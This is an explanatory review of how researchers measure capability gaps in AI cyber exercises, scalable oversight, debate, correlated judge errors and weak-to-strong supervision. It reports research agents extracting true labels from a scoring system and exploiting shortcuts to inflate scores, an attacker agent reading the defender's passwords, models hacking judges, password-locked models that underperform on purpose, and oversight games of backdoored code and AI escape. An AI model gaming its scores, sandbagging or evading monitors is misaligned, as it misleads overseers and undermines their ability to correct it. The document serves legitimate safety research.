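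Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the Opus 4.6 defender cut the number of captured machines from 11 to 6. One of the undefended sessions also ended at 6, after some workstations crashed, so the tripling of the time is better evidence that the defender helped. On the linked organisations' network, the number of captured machines reportedly fell from 16 to none, but that compares about 48 hours of attack without a defender to less than seven hours with one. The first undefended session, with three machines captured in four hours, is a fairer baseline. alias2-mini also put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and strong passwords and other existing defences provided most of the protection. With only one run for each defender on each network, nobody can tell how much of the difference was chance.

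### When disruption has a price

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, set a penalty for disrupting the network. Automated attack software ran for two hours at a time on a range of 37 machines. The defender could switch off a machine or cut its connections to other parts of the network. Penalties built up for as long as the attacker controlled a machine or the defender kept one out of use, and they were higher for more important machines.

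The researchers ran 134 of these episodes with four automated policies. One did nothing, one responded to every alert by a fixed rule, and two had learned by trial and error in a simulator, one of them with false and missing alerts. Five people experienced in reading security logs also tried the task. In the runs below, simulated employees used the network, and their ordinary work set off false alerts. The first three columns of figures are for an attacker targeting one particular machine.

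| Defender | Intrusion cost | Disruption cost | Total | Total against a wide-ranging attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained agent, practised with errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the targeted attacker, the first trained agent was the best defender by intrusions alone, and people were the worst of the active defenders. But that agent had the highest total cost. Doing nothing had a lower total cost than any automated defender and about the same as people. Against the wide-ranging attacker, people cut the total cost by almost three-quarters, while the best automated agent cut it by about a fifth. Only three people faced one attacker and two faced the other, but the difference is large.

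False alerts took up the defender's time as well as reducing uptime. The automated agents could take only one action every 30 seconds. Adding the simulated employees raised the fixed rule's intrusion cost from 931 to 1,479, and Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while the agent dealt with harmless events.

The ranking also depends on how much weight disruption gets relative to intrusion. Against the targeted attacker, the better trained agent prevented 1,228 points of intrusion harm by causing 4,157 points of disruption. Using that agent would make sense only for an organisation that weights intrusions at least 3.4 times or so as heavily as this scale does. That may be reasonable for a weapons laboratory but probably isn't for an online shop.

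### Locked Shields

Locked Shields, organised by NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia, tests people on a much larger scale. *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, the organiser's 2026 announcement, reports more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations. They had to keep essential services running during real-time attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The systems included power grids, air defence and electronic voting. A joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first of 16, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026*. LMT, a Latvian telecoms company, had seven employees on the winning team.

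The exercise ranks defending teams that all face an organised attacking force, known as the Red Team. The ranking can show which team defended best under the exercise's rules, but it does not measure how far the attackers are ahead of the defenders. A weaker Red Team would raise every team's score and might leave the order unchanged. The scores also reflect more than technical skill. According to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace*, the organisers redesigned the scoring for 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience, so a rise in scores from 2024 to 2025 could come from the new rules.

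AI has also become part of the exercise. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a CCDCOE representative linked the year's most novel cyber lesson to AI. The organisers cannot tell from a ranking of teams how much any AI tools contributed. They would need to compare similar teams with and without the tools, facing the same attackers.

### Filling the grid

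To measure a gap in a live contest, an evaluator has to vary the attacker and the defender separately. Suppose an old model and a new one each play both roles, and the new model is better at both. The table gives hypothetical attack success rates.

| Attacker | Old model defends | New model defends |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 6% |
| New model | 50% | 20% |

An evaluator who only tests each model against itself sees 20% both times and may conclude that nothing has changed. The full grid shows that attacking with the new model multiplies the attacker's odds by four, a gain of about 240 rating points, and that defending with it divides those odds by four. The side that adopts it first has a large temporary advantage. Each gain is the difference between the two models' ratings in that role. With more models, the grid can also reveal a defender that is strong against most attackers but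 weak against one.

Many exercises fill only part of such a grid. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) tried two defending models but used Opus 4.6 for every attack. *ACEA* (2026), a test of defences for language models, used one attacker against four defences on four target models. It ran three repeats for one target and a single run for the others, and it tested one of the single-run targets with only the weakest defence. With only one attacker, a defence that does well may be strong in general, or it may just work well against that attacker.

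Jain and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every pairing of attacker and defender, with 105 contests per pairing. For each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks as the best single attacker, though they also used three times as many contests. A single attacker would have missed many of the weaknesses. Averages across tasks hid other weaknesses. In a larger follow-up on one task, attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. On another task, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and Opus 4.6 in none.

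Each side's budget should stay the same across the grid, including tokens, money, the length of the match, any head start, and what the side knows about the network. The two sides also need separate machines. In an early run in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, they shared one, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrators' passwords. Runs without a defender show how much the attacker achieves unopposed, and runs without an attacker show how much damage the defender does by responding to false alarms. Evaluators should report intrusions and lost service separately for every pairing, so that readers can decide how to weigh them.

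An evaluator needs about 40 runs per pairing to have a good chance of distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 50% one, and about 300 to distinguish 20% from 30%. Those runs should cover several networks, because repeats on one network mostly show how the models do on that network. Three attackers and three defenders with 40 runs per pairing require 360 matches. These take 90 hours at 15 minutes each, but 4,320 hours at 12 hours each, or half a year on a single range. Short matches allow enough repeats but cut off slow attacks, so testing two models over 160 long runs may be a better use of range time than testing six models with one run per pairing.

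## Measuring the gap between an overseer and the system it oversees

Nobody knows before a cyber exercise which side is ahead, but a developer who uses one AI system to check another often does, because the overseer is an older or cheaper model, or one that the developer trusts because it is less capable. It remains unclear how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is weaker by a known amount. The success rate can fall even if the overseer doesn't change. For example, the Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed two to three times too many projects once the workers improved.

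### Two role ratings, each with its own curve

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to evade it. Models play both roles against one another, and the researchers fit two ratings for each model, O for overseeing and E for evading. The usual rating formula converts the evader's E minus the overseer's O into the probability that oversight succeeds.

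The paper's new step is to predict both ratings from a model's general ability g, for which it uses the Chatbot Arena rating. Each role rating follows a curve that is flat, then rising, then flat again:

- if g is below g₁, role rating = lowest level
- if g is between g₁ and g₂, role rating = lowest level + m × (g − g₁)
- if g is above g₂, role rating = highest level

Below g₁, a model cannot play the game at all. Between g₁ and g₂, the slope m is how many role points a model gains for each point of general ability. Above g₂, extra ability brings no benefit, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The researchers first tried the curve on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and all three stages appeared. In the oversight games, they kept a flat stage only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

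### Four oversight games

The last column gives the estimated success rate when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's job | Who gains from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | The overseer only | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player among six who is secretly working against the rest | Both, the overseer more | 13.5% |
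| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a deliberately hidden fault | Both, the overseen system more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a text simulation | Mostly the overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. A random player almost never wins the other three games, so comparing the raw scores makes Debate seem far safer than the others.

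The code game has the most worrying slopes, because each new generation of models would raise the overseen system's rating more than the overseer's. Stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the reviewer. The evasion rating in this game therefore measures programming skill as well as deception, and its slope doesn't mean that stronger models are better at concealment.

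Wargames has favourable slopes and the lowest success rate. Slopes describe how the odds change as models improve, while the heights of the two lines determine the odds at the start. Suppose the overseer has general ability g and the overseen system has g + gap. On the rising parts of the curves,

E − O = constant + m_E × gap + (m_E − m_O) × g

The last term disappears only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, success depends on how capable both systems are as well as on the gap between them. For example, suppose the overseer gains one role point per point of general ability and its opponent gains none. If both gain 200 points of general ability, the gap stays the same but the overseer's odds of success rise by a factor of 3.2. With the slopes reversed, its odds fall by the same factor. Anyone reporting a success rate at a 400-point gap therefore needs to specify which overseer it applies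 to.

### A chain of overseers

A large gap can be divided into smaller steps. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on up to the target system. The paper calls this nested scalable oversight. It succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. The percentages in the table of games already assume the best number of steps for each game.

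Suppose both slopes are 1 and the target is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability. Suppose also that the target's evasion rating is 300 points above that overseer's oversight rating, which is the gap in the particular game, or domain gap. A system no more capable than the overseer would then have an evasion rating 200 points below the overseer's rating (300 − 500). With n equal steps, each link covers 500 ÷ n points of general ability, and

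chance that the chain holds = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((500 ÷ n − 200) ÷ 400))]ⁿ

| Steps | Overseer's position at each link | Each link holds | Whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 behind | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 33 ahead | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 75 ahead | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 150 ahead | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Going from one step to two almost triples each link's chance of success, which more than offsets the need to succeed twice. A third step raises each link's chance by only about a quarter, which is not enough to offset the risk of another failure. Even with tiny steps, an overseer checking its equal has a lead of only 200 points in this example and succeeds 76% of the time, so at least one link in a long chain will almost always fail.

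The best number of steps depends on how much the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. If both slopes are 1 and the overseer has no such advantage, one step is always best. As the advantage becomes very large, the best number approaches the general gap × 2.3 ÷ 400, which is about three steps for a gap of 500 and nine for a gap of 1,500.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the links fail independently. If links tend to hold or fail together, the product underestimates the chance that the whole chain holds. The calculation also covers only one use of the chain. For repeated use, the researchers suggest reporting a half-life, the number of rounds after which the chance of having avoided every failure drops to 50%. A chain that holds 99% of the time has a half-life of 69 rounds, while one that holds 18% of the time has an 82% chance of failing in the first round.

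### How far to trust the curves

The 14 models in the study had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. No pair was 400 points apart, so the headline percentages come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data.

The researchers consider Arena ratings a reasonably reliable but imperfect proxy for general intelligence. The imperfection can matter for particular pairs of models. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 are level in Arena but far apart in Game Arena, yet the fitted curves would give them identical ratings as overseers.

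The games are also role-play. The models followed prompts that told them to deceive or escape, and in Wargames another language model decided who had won. A model that writes a good escape story may be unable to carry out the plan, and a model that tries to avoid oversight unprompted may behave differently from one told to do so. Each of the four debate datasets supplied only 20 questions, and on one of them greater ability did little to help either side.

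For these reasons, the percentages are weak forecasts for current systems. The method is more useful than the numbers because it requires evaluators to measure both roles and check whether the overseer is getting stronger or weaker relative to the system it oversees as models improve.

### When the overseer doesn't know what to compare

The curves model an overseer's success as a function of its ability. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measures how much of that success depends instead on the instructions the overseer is given. Xu defines the gap as the difference between an overseer's accuracy and the best accuracy its evidence allows, rather than between two systems.

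In the experiment, an assistant tells a customer a personal detail from the files, and the overseer reads the exchange and decides whether the detail came from another customer's record. Xu scores balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean exchanges approved. The ceiling is

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different clean and leaking exchanges look. If the leak is simply another plausible address, TV is 0 and nobody can beat 50%. If the assistant gives a blood type as a delivery address, TV is 1, and a 20-line program scores 100%.

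Nine language models averaged only 60.9% on those obvious cases. Their shortfalls ranged from 30 to 49 points and did not detectably track capability (rank correlation 0.15). Nine models are enough to detect only a strong correlation, so a moderate one could still exist.

Xu then asked, in one added sentence, whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Across the seven models that took both versions, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which removed 61% of the shortfall from 100%. Accuracy on the undecidable cases stayed at chance, so the added sentence had not revealed the answer. If accuracy is treated as a chance of winning, the improvement equals about 220 rating points.

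Evidence helped more when the models also had a rule for using it. Six models that received the customer's true record averaged 68.2%, and all six scored 100% once Xu also told them to compare the record with the assistant's statement. Few real overseers have such a record, but running the same request again with another customer's data in the system gives a substitute. With this substitute and the comparison rule, the nine models averaged 90.0%, ranging from 70% to 100%.

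An overseer's rating therefore applies to a model with the particular instructions and evidence it was given, just as a benchmark score depends on elicitation. But someone has to know what the overseer should compare. When Xu told models to compare only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail and 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When told to compare everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges.

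Xu's results do not refute the rating curves, because the test does not include a system that gets better at avoiding detection. The strongest overseers were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, and capability may explain some of the 16 points that remained after the added sentence. The results are better evidence that a badly specified job can cause a poor score than that capability is irrelevant.

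A training experiment compares the effects of the gap and the judge's own quality more directly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) rewarded small models for winning a judge's approval on school mathematics problems and tracked how many wrong answers the judge came to accept. In two comparisons specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model became unreliable sooner, the opposite of what would be expected if only the gap mattered. Across 12 pairings, the final level of wrongly accepted answers correlated at −0.69 with the judge's initial skill at telling right answers from wrong ones and at −0.30 with the gap. Twelve pairings are too few to formally separate the two explanations, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the model it judged.

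### Debate with a weaker judge

Debate is meant to help a weaker judge by having strong models find the flaws in each other's answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five model pairings on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, the judge heard only from the proposer.

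The table shows each pair's solving rates converted into rating points. The gain is measured in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own check of the answer rather than summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Solving rates | Gap in rating points | Gain from debate | Judge checked |
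|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 427 | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 231 | +15.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | 95 | −0.2 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 70 | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 65 | +1.4 | 31% |

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since debate helped at a gap of 70 points and failed at 95. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic could solve more problems than the judge but was no better at recognising a wrong answer. To predict whether debate will help, an evaluator should therefore measure the gap in judging as well as the gap in solving. With only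 five pairings, this is only a good hypothesis, and a simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues found that one critique worked as well as a full exchange, but more rounds can help during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal helped most when the judge was weak. Training with a deliberately weakened judge and the extra rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no extra rebuttal. This is close to a handicap measurement that expresses the judge's weakness in turns of debate.

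The best format may also depend on the size of the gap. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing for a verdict. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average and lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of advising models.

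In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but hearing a single advocate did not help them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite a significant change), and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

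The paper's title is broader than these results. People gained 16 percentage points and GPT-5.2 fewer than six, but in rating points the gains are closer, at about 114 and 90. People also started lower, partly because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the participants held a false belief about the topic. When the researchers gave AI judges true or false beliefs in the same way, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while three other leading models barely changed. Although the protocol helped people more than it helped GPT-5.2, their final accuracy was still far below the model's accuracy when judging without planted beliefs.

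Carro and colleagues also did not measure how far each judge was behind the debaters. They used leaderboard rankings to establish that the debaters were stronger, so their results cannot be used to plot success against the size of the gap.

### Errors that judge and judged share

A rating formula assumes that only the difference between two ratings matters. But an overseer may be unusually bad at checking a particular system because both make the same mistakes.

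*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without an answer key has to solve a problem itself to grade an answer to it. Other evidence partly supports this. *S2J* (2025) found that models with similar problem-solving ability were similarly good at judging, but they also misjudged some answers to problems they could solve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge picked the better of two answers 87.7% of the time for requests where it could have improved the answer unaided, and 72.2% where it could not.

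Shared mistakes are common even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Models used as judges overrated weaker models by accepting mistakes they shared, and underrated stronger ones by rejecting correct answers that the judges themselves had missed.

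This can shrink a measured capability gap. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly, the judge 80% and model B 70%, and each correctly answers every question that a weaker one does. The judge accepts any answer that matches its own, and two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time. A matches the judge on the 80% of questions that both get right and on another 6% that both get wrong, so it scores 86%. B matches the judge on 70% and 12%, so it scores 82%. The measured gap is four percentage points instead of the true 20, and a lead of 235 rating points shrinks to 52.

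Similarity can even reverse a ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Models' mistakes also grew more alike as the models became more capable.

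Adding overseers helps less than their number suggests. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families on a language-reasoning test, which makes them worth 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. In up to 28% of comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the evidence did not support it.

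Choosing a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlated with those of models built specifically for making decisions, even with each vendor's higher tier. Some evidence suggests that mixing models helps when judges discuss a case. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not improve single-model panels.

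The important number for oversight is how often all the overseers miss the same problem. Two overseers that each miss 20% of problems would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but about 10% if their errors had a correlation of 0.39. In an extreme case, two leading models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's leak test, but a simple statistical check showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Correcting that bias overturned three of the study's findings.

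## How much of a stronger model's ability a weaker supervisor can bring out

A weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Developers train models partly on judgements about which answers are good, and when the supervisor is weaker than the model, some of those judgements are wrong. The stronger model may learn the supervisor's mistakes, or it may learn what the supervisor was trying to teach and end up performing better than the supervisor does. Weak-to-strong experiments measure how much better it performs.

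### The experiment and its score

Suppose the task is to decide whether a computer program works. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on programs with true labels ("works" or "fails").
2. Have the supervisor label a new set of programs, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

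All three models then take the same test, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, PGR is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. A student that matches the ceiling gets 100%, while the research group EleutherAI points out that one that imitates its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, gets 0%. Because training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's answers, a good PGR depends on the student not learning to match them exactly.

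PGR can be high even when the student barely outperforms its supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 62% and the student scores 61.5%, PGR is 75%, although the student beat the supervisor by only 1.5 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the whole gap is 20 questions, so five lucky answers from the student would raise PGR by 25 points. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6% on a test of 500 mathematics problems, a gap of 8.2 points. On 5,000 problems, the gap was 10.8 points. One more correct answer from the student on the shorter test changes PGR by 2.4 points, so readers need the supervisor, student and ceiling scores as well as PGR.

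The share of the gap recovered also depends on the scale used. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 90% and the ceiling model 99%, PGR is 77%. In rating points, the student has recovered only 311 of the 728 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 43%, because it still makes ten times as many mistakes as the ceiling model.

### Language, chess and chatbot answers

The experiment and the measure come from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The researchers tested the models on 22 sets of language questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Reward modelling is the closest of these to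 real supervision, because developers use reward models to train assistants.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | What raised PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rewarding confidence in the student's own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Falls | Training intermediate models in between |
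| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant | Training on the conversations first, without the ratings |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but by the smallest margin on the task that matters most. Even if PGR stays constant, the amount of ability that the supervisor fails to bring out grows with the gap between supervisor and ceiling. At a PGR of 50%, for example, it grows from 10 points to 15 when the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

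The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. In reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language questions, but finding that peak requires true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives similar limits mathematically, finding that the supervisor has to be good and that the student must not train too long on its labels.

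The confidence method is designed to reduce this copying. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it disagrees with a label, so Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards it for being confident in its own answer, even when the label differs. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

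When intermediate models are trained, the supervisor teaches a slightly larger model, which then labels examples for a still larger one. This resembles a chain of overseers, except that each student can end up better than its teacher, whereas each extra link in an oversight chain adds another chance to fail. The method clearly helped in chess, where PGR had fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened. It helped only a little on language questions and not at all in reward modelling.

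Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about humans supervising models more capable than themselves. Their student models had probably been trained on human-written material about many of the tasks, so the weak labels only had to bring out what the students had learned from better examples. A future model will also be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, which makes it easier to imitate the supervisor's mistakes. They ran a small test of the first problem with image models, and a student that had not been trained on any classification labels before the experiment still did much better than its supervisor.

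### New data and a simpler alternative

Someone who has enough true labels to train a supervisor could train the large model on them instead. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore compares the student with a copy of the large model trained directly on the few true labels available. In the first example above, the student scored 70% and had a PGR of 50%. If the directly trained copy scored 74%, using the weak supervisor would have been a waste of effort, but the PGR would still be 50%.

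*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on a different kind of data from their training data. The best method, ANCHOR, matched the ceiling on the original kind of data. On the new kind, it scored 5.45 points below a model trained on true labels for that data. A model trained on true labels for the original data scored 5.22 points below that same model, so weak supervision accounted for only 0.23 points of ANCHOR's shortfall. With ordinary weak-to-strong training, weak supervision accounted for 1.15 points of a 6.37-point shortfall.

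The same student can look almost perfect or clearly deficient, depending on which model is used as the ceiling. The model trained on the original data is the right ceiling for judging the supervisor, but the whole 5.45 points matter to anyone who wants to use the student on new data.

### AI agents look for better methods

PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so the problem is easy to give to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer.

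Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the methods to the test.

One of the simple methods had a PGR of 68%. It trained the student first on the half of the examples that the supervisor had labelled most confidently, and then on all of them with smaller adjustments. A more elaborate method reached 93%. It searched the student's internal activity, without using any labels, for a signal that seemed to separate better answers from worse ones, and gave more weight to examples where that signal agreed with the supervisor. In such a method, much of the recovered ability comes from the student's own knowledge, and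 the supervisor mainly indicates which part of it to use.

The methods varied a lot in how well they carried over. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one had a PGR of 94% on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The second-best reached 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

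In a trial on a far larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 78%, so the 97% method may never have been tested at that scale. They suspect that their way of reading the large model's own preferences was too crude. One trial of one method is weak evidence either way about larger models.

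The agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents extracted true labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR went up. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Harder test questions did not expose the shortcuts in the mathematics and code data, because the same shortcuts worked on them. A high PGR therefore doesn't prove that the supervisor taught the student anything.

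A follow-up had more success with larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The score resembles PGR, since it is the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that a method closes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents the work as building on the weak-to-strong study, but the fixes were tested on public benchmarks and no weak supervisor was involved. The work is therefore good evidence that agents can find training methods that carry over to somewhat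 larger models, but little evidence about learning from a teacher who is often wrong.

### What PGR leaves out

PGR requires true labels, both to score the test and to train the ceiling model. Nobody has those labels when supervision really is too weak to check the answers. Researchers can therefore calculate PGR only on tasks where they don't need the weak supervisor, and must assume that the result carries over to tasks where they do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same obstacle for alignment methods in general, which researchers can currently test reliably only on models weaker than people. One of its suggestions is to use research questions that were settled after the model's training data ends, so that researchers know the answers but the training data doesn't contain them.

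*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) partly addresses the lack of labels by comparing the two models' internal representations and measuring how much of the strong model's main structure has no counterpart in the weak one. In three sets of experiments, each pairing one strong model with between 22 and 150 weak ones, this measure correlated strongly with how well the strong model performed under the weak one's supervision. It could help a developer choose between supervisors without any labels. But confirming the correlation required labels, so relying on it for tasks that nobody can check is an extrapolation.

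PGR also counts every mistake equally, so two students with the same PGR can differ greatly in how dangerous their mistakes are. The worst mistakes may be those the supervisor has no chance of noticing. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured the share of a student's errors that it made confidently on examples where the supervisor was unsure. This share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across eight combinations of dataset and training method. They call these errors "blind-spot deception", although the measure doesn't test whether the model intended to deceive anyone. The check needs no ceiling model, but it needs human labels to identify the errors. Eight combinations, all using Llama models, are too few to show which training methods are safer.

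Finally, using PGR means assuming that the strong model is trying to do well. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password. Training on answers from a weak model, Llama 7B, made the locked models better than Llama 7B but left them below their full ability. Training on high-quality answers brought them close to full ability on three of four tasks. These models had only been trained to underperform, and it might be harder to bring out the ability of a model that deliberately resisted training.

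A model that holds back can also lower the measured ceiling. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model could score 95%, but it stops at 80% whether it trains on weak labels or true ones. PGR is then 100%, although the student has gained only 20 of the 35 possible points. Even when a model isn't holding back, training on true labels can fall short of what it can do. On Greenblatt and colleagues' fourth task, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, a large gap remained after training on high-quality answers.

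### High PGR, poor oversight

An oversight success rate is measured against a system that is trying to get past the overseer, while PGR is measured on a fixed test with no opponent, so either number can be high while the other is low.

Suppose a developer trains a code reviewer on labels from a weak supervisor. The supervisor classifies 60% of programs correctly, the ceiling is 96% and the reviewer reaches 95%, for a PGR of 97%. If all the reviewer's remaining mistakes involve one kind of hidden fault, a system that learns to plant only that kind will get past it every time. Burns and colleagues left open whether a reward model with a high PGR would stay accurate once another model trained to maximise its score. In Wang's experiments on judge hacking, judges came to accept more wrong answers as small models trained to win their approval, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

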